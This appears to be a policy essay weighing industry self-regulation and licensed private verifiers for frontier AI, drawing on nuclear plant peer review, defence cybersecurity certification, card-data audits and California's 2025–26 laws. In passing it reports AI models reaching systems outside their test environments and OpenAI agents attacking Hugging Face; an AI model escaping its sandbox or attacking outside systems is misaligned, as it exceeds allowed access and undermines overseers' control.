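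Utilities set up INPO within the year. They acted without federal direction but soon had a form of official approval, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). The Kemeny Commission, which the Carter administration had appointed to investigate the accident, noted that INPO could be an appropriate body to set standards and evaluate plants independently.

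The title of Joseph Rees's history of INPO's first decade, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes the industry's position after the accident at Three Mile Island. The public did not distinguish between good utilities and bad ones, so a second accident anywhere might have closed every reactor in the country. The Price-Anderson Act also tied the utilities together financially. If an accident at any US plant causes more damage than that plant's own insurance covers, every reactor operator has to contribute. The maximum is now more than $150 million per reactor.

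### What happens in an evaluation

INPO has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other utilities spends about two weeks at each plant. They watch operators on shift and in a simulator, follow maintenance crews and read the plant's records of past faults. Jeff Place, an executive vice president of INPO, told Gallier that when a team finds a serious enough gap, it writes up an "area for improvement" with its causes, and INPO works with the plant to close the gap.

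INPO also monitors plants between visits. All its stations now report the same data, so a utility can compare its reactors with one another and with the rest of the industry. Place says that just under 70 per cent of stations are in the category that needs the least attention, and that INPO wants 90 per cent there by 2030.

INPO rates each plant from 1 (the best) to 5 and keeps the ratings from the public. Rees describes how the head of INPO showed them, company by company, to the utilities' chief executives at an annual meeting. Executives with the best plants were congratulated, and those with the worst had to sit through the comparison in front of people they knew. Rees treats this as central to INPO's power, because chief executives found it much harder to ignore each other than to ignore a plant inspector's complaint.

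Insurers also use INPO's practices as a key reference when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what premium, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho 2026, E&E News). One of the main insurers, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, is a mutual owned by the utilities, so a badly run plant is a direct financial risk to its peers.

Training is the only part of INPO's work directly linked to federal regulation. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule requires plants to train their staff to a certain standard, and the NRC relies on INPO to run the accreditation, in effect delegating the task. Every six years, a five-person panel considers whether to renew a utility's accreditation. Three of the five must come from outside the nuclear utilities, and INPO draws the panels from a pool that includes NRC nominees. The NRC checks once a year that the process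 still meets the intent of its rule.

The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Staff accept the intrusion partly because INPO keeps the results confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold reports that INPO had shared with it. But this confidentiality means the public has to take most of INPO's judgements on trust.

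### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

One of two well-known tests of INPO came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. In the 1980s INPO repeatedly warned the company's executives about how they were running the plant, but they changed little. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on shift in the control room.

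The company proposed a recovery plan that concentrated on the plant and its operators. INPO thought the problem lay higher up in the company. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company that its basic approach to managing nuclear plants had not changed, and called Peach Bottom an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. The company's president and chairman both left soon afterwards, and the plant did not restart until 1989.

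INPO had applied peer pressure for years, but Philadelphia Electric's executives ignored it while the plant was earning money. The shutdown made delay expensive. INPO then gave a diagnosis that reached further into the company's management than regulators usually go, and the directors could no longer dismiss it. Rees concludes that INPO's authority depends on the NRC's power in the background.

Davis-Besse is a harder case for INPO's supporters. In March 2002 workers repairing a cracked nozzle there found a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick held in the pressure. The corrosion had probably been going on for several years. One sign was that rust kept clogging the filters of the radiation monitors, which staff were changing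 every couple of days instead of once a month.

INPO evaluates every US reactor so often that its teams must have visited Davis-Besse during those years, yet they did not get anyone to look under the boric acid on the reactor's lid. INPO does not publish its evaluations, so outsiders can't easily tell what it had concluded about the plant beforehand. If it gave the plant a poor rating, it saw trouble and could not force a change, as at Peach Bottom, whereas a good rating would mean its evaluators were wrong.

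The regulator did no better. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2004 that the NRC had regarded the plant's owner as a good performer. The NRC had also let the plant run six weeks past the date it first wanted for an inspection of the nozzles. The case therefore doesn't support relying on government inspectors alone, but it does weaken the claim that peers know where to look. Many engineers in the industry believed that boric acid on a hot vessel lid would dry into a fairly harmless powder, and a visiting engineer who shared that belief would overlook the same deposits as the plant's own staff.

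### How much of the improvement is INPO's

US nuclear plants have improved a great deal since 1979. They ran at a little under 60 per cent of their capacity in 1980 and have run at about 90 per cent since the early 2000s. The safety record looks better too. The accident at Three Mile Island came after roughly 500 reactor-years of commercial operation in the United States (one reactor running for one year is a reactor-year). There have been about 4,500 since then, without another accident of that kind. If the risk had stayed at one accident per 500 reactor-years, the expected number would be:

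4,500 ÷ 500 = 9

A rate estimated from a single accident is very rough, but the improvement is much more likely to be real than luck. It is harder to decide who should get the credit. The NRC tightened its rules on equipment, control rooms and training after the accident. Owners closed some of the worst plants. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, linked the restructuring of electricity markets and the concentration of reactors in fewer companies to a 10 per cent increase in operating performance, mostly through fewer and shorter outages.

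Researchers cannot compare members with non-members because, according to INPO, every organisation licensed to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has continuously been a member. Camacho cites 1998 modelling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that found INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This is fairly weak evidence, because a model can separate INPO's effect from other influences only by making assumptions about them. Place himself gives most of the credit to the utilities' own teams and lists INPO alongside several other organisations.

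INPO probably made nuclear power safer. It passed lessons between companies that had not been sharing them, and that lack of sharing was the specific failure behind Three Mile Island. At Peach Bottom, it identified a management problem that the company had denied. But nobody has a good estimate of how much INPO helped, and anyone who cites the industry's whole safety record to argue for "an INPO for AI" is claiming too much.

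### Guidance that the industry drafts and the regulator endorses

Nuclear power has a second way of using the industry's knowledge, which is closer to writing standards. The NRC sets a requirement, the industry drafts guidance on how to meet it, and the NRC endorses the guidance if it is good enough, often with changes.

In March 2012, for example, a year after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, the NRC ordered every US plant to prepare to keep its fuel cool through a disaster worse than the plant's designers had assumed. The equipment for this needed "reasonable protection" from outside events such as floods and earthquakes, another phrase that an engineer cannot apply directly. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, drafted a guide, NEI 12-06, to fill in the details. Under the guide, a site keeps one set of portable equipment for each reactor plus a spare, so a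 site with two reactors needs three. The guide also describes acceptable ways to store the equipment for each kind of hazard. The NRC endorsed it, with clarifications, that August.

Five months is very fast compared with the European committees on AI. The industry already knew its own plants, and it was writing for a regulator that had issued a binding order and employed engineers who could judge the draft. The order and the engineers both matter because the Nuclear Energy Institute also lobbies for its members, who would prefer cheap requirements. INPO keeps more distance from politics, and Place says it is not involved in policymaking.

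### New companies that don't want to join

In 2026 INPO faced companies that saw little reason to take part, a problem its founders did not have. Dozens of firms, many started by Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, want to build new kinds of reactor. Of nine companies in a US Department of Energy pilot programme, Camacho found only one, Natura Resources, in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that businesses will question any structure that does not directly contribute to their profits, and that newcomers have not seen the gains in reliability that made INPO worthwhile for the utilities.

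The start-ups also have more specific objections. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors. Place told Gallier that developers understandably want to protect their designs from competitors, and that INPO was arranging nondisclosure agreements so that they could talk. The utilities had shared operating experience for decades with little trouble of this sort because they bought their reactors from other companies.

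In July 2026, TerraPower, which is developing a sodium-cooled reactor, became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO as a member. That is good news for INPO, but TerraPower is not typical of the firms that have been reluctant to join. It was already in the supplier programme and had begun building a 345-megawatt plant in Wyoming with an NRC permit. It also plans to apply for an operating licence under rules that would subject it to the NRC's training requirement anyway. A company planning a microreactor on a Department of Energy site has fewer of these reasons to join.

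Meanwhile, the NRC plans to reduce its inspections of power plants, and Nieh has justified such changes by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. This is worrying after Peach Bottom, because if the regulator does less when the industry polices itself, the industry's body loses some of the outside pressure that made companies listen to it.

### What AI companies have built so far

AI's closest equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes reports on how developers write their safety frameworks and on how to test models for biological and cyber risks, and it helped set up a fund for outside research. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, much as INPO circulates lessons from one plant's mishap to the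 rest. The forum has no counterpart to INPO's plant evaluations, though, and it publishes no ratings of its members.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since discussed something stronger. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees stockbrokers under government supervision. According to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would staff the body and test advanced models before deployment, the industry would fund it, and the government would oversee it.

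The companies' later plan has no government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they were going ahead with it and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the body's planned name. According to Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, a Bengali summary of The Information's reporting, the body would turn the companies' safety promises into specific, testable criteria. The founders had not decided whether it would also do the testing, and that decision will largely determine whether it resembles RTCA or INPO.

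### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The second half of the document's title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which some commentators discuss as a separate agreement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links the accord to a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had reached systems outside their test environments.

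The accord describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls, and an independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance and contains no technical standards for what an auditor must test.

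The wording is also weak. A former negotiator for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, analyzes it in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and the negotiator says any government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. The word "will" appears only where the companies promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the accord's firmest commitment is that the industry will write its own standards.

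Officials met the signatories again on 3 December and agreed some dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists from a White House statement:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
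| Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Oddly, a company may hire its auditor a month before it settles the minimum standards for the controls the auditor will examine. Its board committee might also meet to review compliance before those standards exist. Since each company sets its own internal standards, auditors at two companies could both report no problems after checking very different things.

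Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, supports the accord on behalf of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and sees its flexibility as a strength. Developers can choose auditors who suit their systems without waiting for a government to license any. Londono also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission might enforce the commitments. The commission can act against companies that deceive the public, so it could pursue a signatory that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor. A case over a poor audit would be much harder to bring, because the accord does not define a good one.

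That gap is Desai's main complaint in *Schellman CEO* (2026). The accord does not say who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls, agree to a narrow assessment of them and then issue a favourable report that customers mistake for a general endorsement. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of the auditors' work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from such rules. The objection is still correct, as anyone can confirm by reading the accord's single page. The commercial interest matters more for the remedy, because requiring accreditation would favour firms that already have it.

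### How far the comparison with nuclear power holds

The argument for an industry body assumes, first, that one company's accident harms the whole industry. The AI incidents of summer 2026 give this some support, because three companies' mishaps led to political pressure on six. But a business that loses faith in one AI model can switch to another company's, which a utility's customers could not do in 1979, so one developer's scandal may bring its competitors new customers. The US also has no law like the Price-Anderson Act that makes every AI developer pay for one developer's accident.

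Companies can disagree about how much one company's failures affect the rest, as the reactor start-ups do, so INPO's near-universal membership may be hard to repeat. Scripps News cites reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised Trump against a FINRA-like body. House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was "no consensus among them" on standards. A body without Meta, or without developers in China, could do little about an accident at one of those companies that turned the public against the whole industry.

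Competition is a bigger obstacle. When INPO began, most utilities were regional monopolies with regulated prices, so a utility lost nothing by teaching another how to maintain its pumps. INPO survived when many electricity markets later opened to competition, which is encouraging, but by then the habit of sharing was well established. AI developers compete directly for customers and staff, and an evaluator who wanted to understand a model's risks might need to see how the company trained it. OpenAI would probably not let Google's engineers watch its training runs for two weeks. The companies could hire independent staff, as Hassabis proposed, but INPO's visitors are useful partly because they do the same job as the people they visit, and the body would lose that advantage. Sharing is more realistic for things like new methods of attack, because a warning helps every developer and reveals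 little about the sender's own models.

Insurers have much less leverage in AI as well. A US reactor cannot legally operate without insurance, so an insurer that takes INPO's view seriously can charge a bad plant much more. Developers in the United States can legally train and release frontier models without insurance. Insurers also have decades of data on reactors but almost none on the AI harms that worry people most. A law making insurance compulsory could give insurers more leverage, but they would still need someone to tell them which developers were better risks.

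Antitrust law limits what the companies can agree to. O'Keefe and colleagues noted that US law gives genuine standard-setting some protection, and a common test for dangerous capabilities would probably carry fairly little legal risk. An agreement among competitors to delay their products is much riskier, even if their real motive is safety. This matters because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for developers to slow down deliberately. Smaller companies may also be unable to afford tests that the largest ones design for themselves. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the head of Cohere, a smaller developer, called the big laboratories a "cartel". Government supervision of the body would ease some of these concerns, but the three companies have left that part of Hassabis's proposal out.

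The comparison is weakest on the regulator's power. Philadelphia Electric listened to INPO once the NRC had closed its plant, but the accord gives no US agency the power to stop a training run or a release. The White House reviews models before release only if a company volunteers them. An industry body that found a member's safeguards inadequate could embarrass or expel the company, but the company could still release its model. The body would have stronger backing in the EU, where the Commission can order a model's recall.

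## The case for private verifiers licensed by the state

A licensing scheme could give private verifiers the legal power that an industry body lacks. In its fullest form, the state sets the outcomes developers must achieve and requires each developer to hire a verifier, which decides how to test for those outcomes. Verifiers compete for customers, and the state can withdraw the licence of any that performs badly. The scheme is attractive because private companies would supply speed and expertise, while elected governments would still decide how much safety to require.

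### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) sets out the best-known version of this idea, which the two first proposed in December 2019. Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University who studies law and regulation. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate.

Hadfield and Clark start from two failings of existing regulation. The first, which they call the technical deficit, is that legislators and agencies cannot turn legal requirements into technical ones fast enough. Governments therefore leave the details to industry standards bodies. This produces the second failing, a democratic deficit, because many of the details are choices about values. For example, engineers have no special authority to decide how much efficiency a society should give up to protect some of its members from harm.

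In a regulatory market, the government would set the required outcomes and license private companies to regulate. Suppose a government wants hiring software not to put any group at an unjustified disadvantage. To get a licence as a private regulator, a company must show that its methods achieve this outcome. The government licenses several such companies and requires every employer that uses hiring software to buy the services of one. The private regulator can write detailed rules, inspect and impose penalties, much as a public agency would. It can also develop new methods, such as a program that continuously samples an employer's decisions. The government audits the private regulators against the outcome it set.

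Several methods would run side by side and the government could compare their results, whereas a standards committee settles on one text. According to the earlier paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), private regulators would compete on things like price and convenience rather than on how well they protect the public, because each must achieve the government's outcome to keep its licence. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to bring investment in new monitoring technology, which they think governments are unlikely to build. A private regulator could also hold licences in many countries, even if those countries wanted somewhat different outcomes.

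Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not suit every case, and the full model has not been tried in AI. Some of its parts have been tried in cybersecurity, including outside assessors with official standing and a requirement that companies pay them.

### Defence contractors and the CMMC scheme

The US Department of Defense buys from companies that hold sensitive but unclassified information, such as drawings of aircraft parts. From the end of 2017, its contracts required these companies to follow SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A company vouched for itself by signing the contract, and the department rarely checked. In 2019 the department's inspector general examined a sample of contractors and found that they were not consistently using strong passwords or multifactor authentication, which requires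 a second proof of identity. The department decided it could no longer take contractors' word for their security and began to build the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC).

The 110 requirements fall into 14 families, including access control, staff training and physical protection. Many are fairly general, so a companion guide from NIST breaks them into 320 smaller points. An assessor can check each point by reading documents, interviewing staff or testing equipment.

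The department also supplied a scoring formula. A company starts with 110 points and loses 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement it fails, depending on how much damage the gap could do. There are 44 requirements worth up to 5 points, 14 worth 3 and 51 worth 1. The remaining requirement is a written security plan, which carries no points because an assessor cannot score a company without one. A company that has a plan and nothing else would therefore score:

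110 − (44 × 5 + 14 × 3 + 51 × 1) = 110 − 313 = −203

A more typical company might have no multifactor authentication (5 points), encrypt its files with software that lacks the required federal validation (3 points) and fail four one-point requirements. Its score would be 110 − 5 − 3 − 4 = 98. A company can get a conditional certificate with 88 points if it fixes the remaining gaps within 180 days. This company would still fail, because the rules don't let it postpone anything as important as multifactor authentication.

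A self-reported score can be wrong even when the formula for calculating it is exact. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that the true figure was −142. MORSECORP left the old score in place until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle a fraud claim. One case can't show how common such errors are, but it does show that a company under threat of prosecution can take years to correct a score that an assessor could have corrected in a week or two.

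CMMC has three levels. Companies that hold only basic contract information assess themselves against 15 requirements. Most companies that hold more sensitive information need an outside assessment against 110 requirements. A small number working on the most critical programmes must meet 24 more, which government assessors check.

The department contracts with the Cyber AB, a private non-profit, to authorise and accredit the outside assessment companies. Government staff first check that each of these companies can protect its own systems. The contractor chooses and pays its assessor. An assessor may not certify a contractor that it helped to prepare during the previous three years. A certificate lasts three years, and a senior official of the contractor must affirm every year that the contractor still complies.

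The roll-out has been slow, even though the list of requirements already existed. The department published the first version of CMMC in January 2020, simplified it in 2021 and began putting it into contracts on 10 November 2025. In the first year it asked mostly for self-assessments. The second phase, which makes outside certificates a normal condition of new contracts involving the more sensitive information, was due to start on 10 November 2026, almost seven years after the first version. The rule phases in the top level from November 2027 and reaches all applicable contracts a year later.

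There may also be too few assessors. The department estimated in 2024 that about 76,600 companies would need an outside certificate, but in late 2025 fewer than a hundred companies were authorised to carry out the assessments. If a hundred companies shared the work equally over three years, each would have to complete about 255 assessments a year, or roughly one every working day.

CMMC is good evidence that self-attestation can fail and that a government can build a workforce of private assessors, given enough time. It is weaker evidence for a regulatory market, because the government wrote the requirements, the scoring formula and the pass mark, so assessors can compete on price and availability but hardly at all on method. It is also too early to tell whether certified contractors lose less information to spies.

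### Payment cards and the Target breach

The payment-card industry has used private assessors for much longer, and mostly without a statute. Visa, Mastercard and three other card networks back a common standard, PCI DSS, which dates from 2004 and has 12 main requirements for protecting card data. The networks impose the standard on the banks that process card payments, which impose it on shops. A shop that ignores it risks penalties and eventually losing the ability to take cards. The largest retailers generally hire an assessor every year from a list kept by the industry's standards council, while small shops assess themselves with a questionnaire.

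In September 2013 an assessor certified that Target, one of the largest US retailers, met the standard. Two months later, thieves entered Target's network with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They moved to the tills, installed software that copied card details as customers paid, and took about 40 million card numbers between late November and mid-December. A system Target had recently bought to detect such software raised alarms on 30 November, but the company's security staff did not act in time.

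Target's certificate was evidence that an assessor had found the required controls in the systems examined at the time, but it could not show that they would still be working at Christmas. Verizon, which sells these assessments, found that only about 28 per cent of the organisations it studied in 2019 met the whole standard when checked between annual certifications. A certificate also cannot show that staff will respond to an alarm or that the assessor chose the right systems to examine.

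A Visa executive said in 2009 that no company had yet been found compliant with the card security standard at the time of its breach. This is weak evidence that the standard works, because investigators who search a large network after a theft will nearly always find some lapse. If any lapse counts as non-compliance, no breach can count against the standard. The fair test is whether certified retailers suffer fewer thefts than similar uncertified ones, but there is little good public data on that. The standard probably did raise the minimum level of security, for instance by forbidding shops to store cards' security codes. For AI, the gap between inspections is likely to be a bigger problem, since a developer may change a model and its safeguards many times a year.

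### California's laws

California began with a disclosure law, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. The Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the approach as trusting developers to design suitable practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims.

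SB 53's provisions for checking on developers are fairly weak. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to meet opponents' objections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The law also requires developers to report only incidents that meet a high threshold, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Newsom has since asked how to extend reporting to incidents like those of summer 2026.

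SB 813 was an attempt to supply the missing verifiers. It started in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records, and Senator Jerry McNerney replaced the whole text a month later. The successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), set against the dates in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), show how much the idea shrank:

| Version | State body in charge | Effect in a lawsuit over harm |
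|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Certificate is an affirmative defence |
| May 2025 | Attorney General | Certificate creates a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care |
| January 2026 | New state commission | No provision |
| July 2026 | New state commission | Audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| September 2026 (enacted) | Government Operations Agency | Audit is relevant but not conclusive |

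The 2025 versions came closest to a regulatory market. Private bodies would have submitted their own plans for reducing risk, certified models against requirements they had written, and withdrawn certificates from models that fell short. Certification would have given developers protection in court. With an affirmative defence, a developer could answer an injured person's claim by showing that its model had a certificate. With a rebuttable presumption, the court would assume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

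The enacted law gives developers neither. Section 8898.4 provides only that an audit performed under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm, so a court can weigh the audit alongside other evidence. A law firm's summary, Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, tells companies that an audit can help mitigate liability, which is fair as long as they don't take it to mean that an audit will protect them. Section 8898.4 also rules out liability based solely on failing to meet one of the standards.

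Developers do not have to hire a verifier. The law requires the Government Operations Agency to write criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. An applicant must describe its qualifications, its methods and the measurements it proposes to use. An IVO may charge market-rate fees to the company it assesses, but the fees cannot depend on the result.

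One of the last amendments also changed the definition of an audit. In earlier text, an audit was an assessment of whether a model meets minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. In the final text, it is an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An auditor could complete such an assessment without testing whether the model is dangerous.

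AB 1405, a companion law from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covers a wider group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody in California may sell or conduct these audits without registering with the state. Registered auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years and may not review their own earlier work. They also may not assign an audit to anyone who was responsible for its subject at the audited company within the past 12 months. Newsom signed both laws on 9 September 2026.

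The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, issued nine days later, gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for IVOs, eight months before the deadline in SB 813. The agency must finish its preparatory work on the auditor register by 1 December 2027. The order speeds up the agency's work but does not require developers to hire anyone. It does ask for recommendations on whether they should have to, and on whether verifiers should work inside the laboratories.

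Illinois already requires audits. Its SB 315 applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It resembles SB 53, except that each developer must hire a third party every year to check its compliance. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists what the auditor must report, including material departures from the law, the quality of internal controls and the auditor's own conflicts of interest. State officials can see the reports, and the developer publishes a summary. But the developer still writes the safety framework it must follow, so a company with an undemanding framework could get a clean report.

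### The recommendations of November 2026

California's Government Operations Agency went much further in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the report Newsom's order had requested. Hadfield was one of the report's four outside advisers, and its plan includes most elements of a regulatory market. The state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency. Licensed verifiers would turn these standards into test procedures, assess large developers continuously and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lacked independence or technical skill.

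The proposal would make verifiers full translation bodies, because they would write the tests as well as run them. A CMMC assessor, by contrast, applies a list that NIST and the defence department have already written. The verifiers' findings would also be enforceable. Wiblin, who supports the plan, explains that a developer would have to prove its own compliance, and that a court could make that proof a condition of further model development. The state could order an immediate shutdown if a model posed an imminent catastrophic threat.

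The report suggests that the state consider assigning verifiers to developers rather than leaving the choice to the market, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes. Verifiers would then compete for the state's approval and have no reason to please developers, but they would also lose much of the commercial pressure to find cheaper and better methods.

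These recommendations are not binding. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents them as next steps, and legislators could propose bills from 7 December to enact them. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has welcomed the standards and independent verification. Wiblin notes that a law passed in 2027 would not normally take effect until January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect at once but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses, and Wiblin thinks that requirement would make the strongest rules harder to pass.

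### Shopping for a lenient verifier

Developers that choose their own verifiers may choose lenient ones. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the danger to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Bauer-Kahan describes evaluators who act cautiously because they hope developers will give them access again.

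Hadfield and Clark reply that a lenient verifier would fail to achieve the outcome the government set and would lose its licence. That works if the government can observe the outcome, as it can with fraudulent payments, car accidents or the people a hiring program rejects. Catastrophes caused by frontier models are different, because years without one could be due to careful verifiers or to luck. In practice, SB 813 reflects this problem, since applicants qualify on their staff, methods and independence and don't have to demonstrate results.

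Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, used game theory to study how a government might pay verifiers to be careful. In their model, careful checking costs more than it earns from developers, so a careful verifier loses 1 unit before any public payment, while a careless one breaks even and detects nothing. Developers can see which kind they face. In the cases of most interest, they behave safely under a careful verifier and take risks under a careless one. If *g* is the public payment, the verifier's earnings in a simplified version are:

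| When the government pays | Careful verifier | Careless verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Always | *g* − 1 | *g* |
| Only when the verifier catches unsafe behaviour | −1 | 0 |
| Always, unless the verifier missed unsafe behaviour | *g* − 1 | 0 |

A flat payment makes careless verification more profitable than careful verification. Paying a bounty for each unsafe developer caught also fails, because a verifier good enough to deter unsafe behaviour has no one to catch and so earns no bounties. Only the last rule, which Bova and colleagues call a "vigilant" incentive, favours the careful verifier, provided *g* is greater than 1.

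This is a model with no data from real verifiers, and it assumes that the government eventually finds out what a verifier missed. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the government therefore needs a strong monitoring capacity of its own. It also needs this capacity to revoke licences, because it has to recognise bad evaluations to know which verifiers should lose theirs.

Other proposals would make verifiers less dependent on developers. Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluations, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have asked developers to give several groups access and to let evaluators keep editorial control. The evidence on how well such safeguards work comes largely from other fields where the audited company pays, but combining them seems wiser than relying on the threat of a revoked licence.

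Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology worries that a legal duty encourages companies to do the minimum and makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks voluntary testing is more dangerous, because companies can stage it to reassure the public. The defence department's experience supports Bauer-Kahan's view, since many contractors were not reliably doing even the minimum until someone checked.

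### Too few verifiers and too many states

In a letter about AB 1405, opponents from the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked common procedures, professional rules and enough resources. Wiblin, who is on the other side, agrees that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every laboratory in depth.

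Money is part of the problem. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face. It used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI supplied free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). A verifier with a smaller budget, or less goodwill from the developer, might not have managed the work. METR also analysed the incident with a model from the same family as one that took part in it.

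Supporters reply that demand has to come first, because few people will start a verification company while no law requires its services. CMMC suggests that demand does create assessors, but slowly. Assessment companies appeared once certificates became a condition of business, yet the department still needed a phased schedule. The defence assessors also had a settled list of requirements to learn. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is hard to ensure test results reveal much beyond the settings tested. A licence can confirm that a verifier uses the best available methods, but it doesn't remove that limitation.

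TechNet, a trade association, objects that each state will define good practice differently. Ohio has considered its own IVO bill and Connecticut a pilot programme, so a developer could face conflicting requirements. TechNet was objecting to a version of SB 813 with two tiers of state standards, which legislators later dropped. The enacted law requires the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and to accept equivalent reports prepared for other purposes. This reduces duplication but can't prevent another state from setting incompatible requirements.

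A federal scheme would be a more complete answer. A draft bill from June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have a federal centre license IVOs and require large frontier developers to use one twice a year. Until Congress passes something like it, the choice is between uneven state rules and no compulsory verification in most of the country. Uneven rules are a nuisance for developers, but the companies concerned are among the richest in the world and can probably afford some duplicate paperwork. The small AI companies that California's broader auditing rules might reach have a stronger objection.

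### How much an audit can assure

Even with many honest verifiers, "independently audited" could mean anything from a week with a model to permanent access to the company's records. In 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier developers, proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) to distinguish such audits. They range from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous verification designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. AVERI suggests AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

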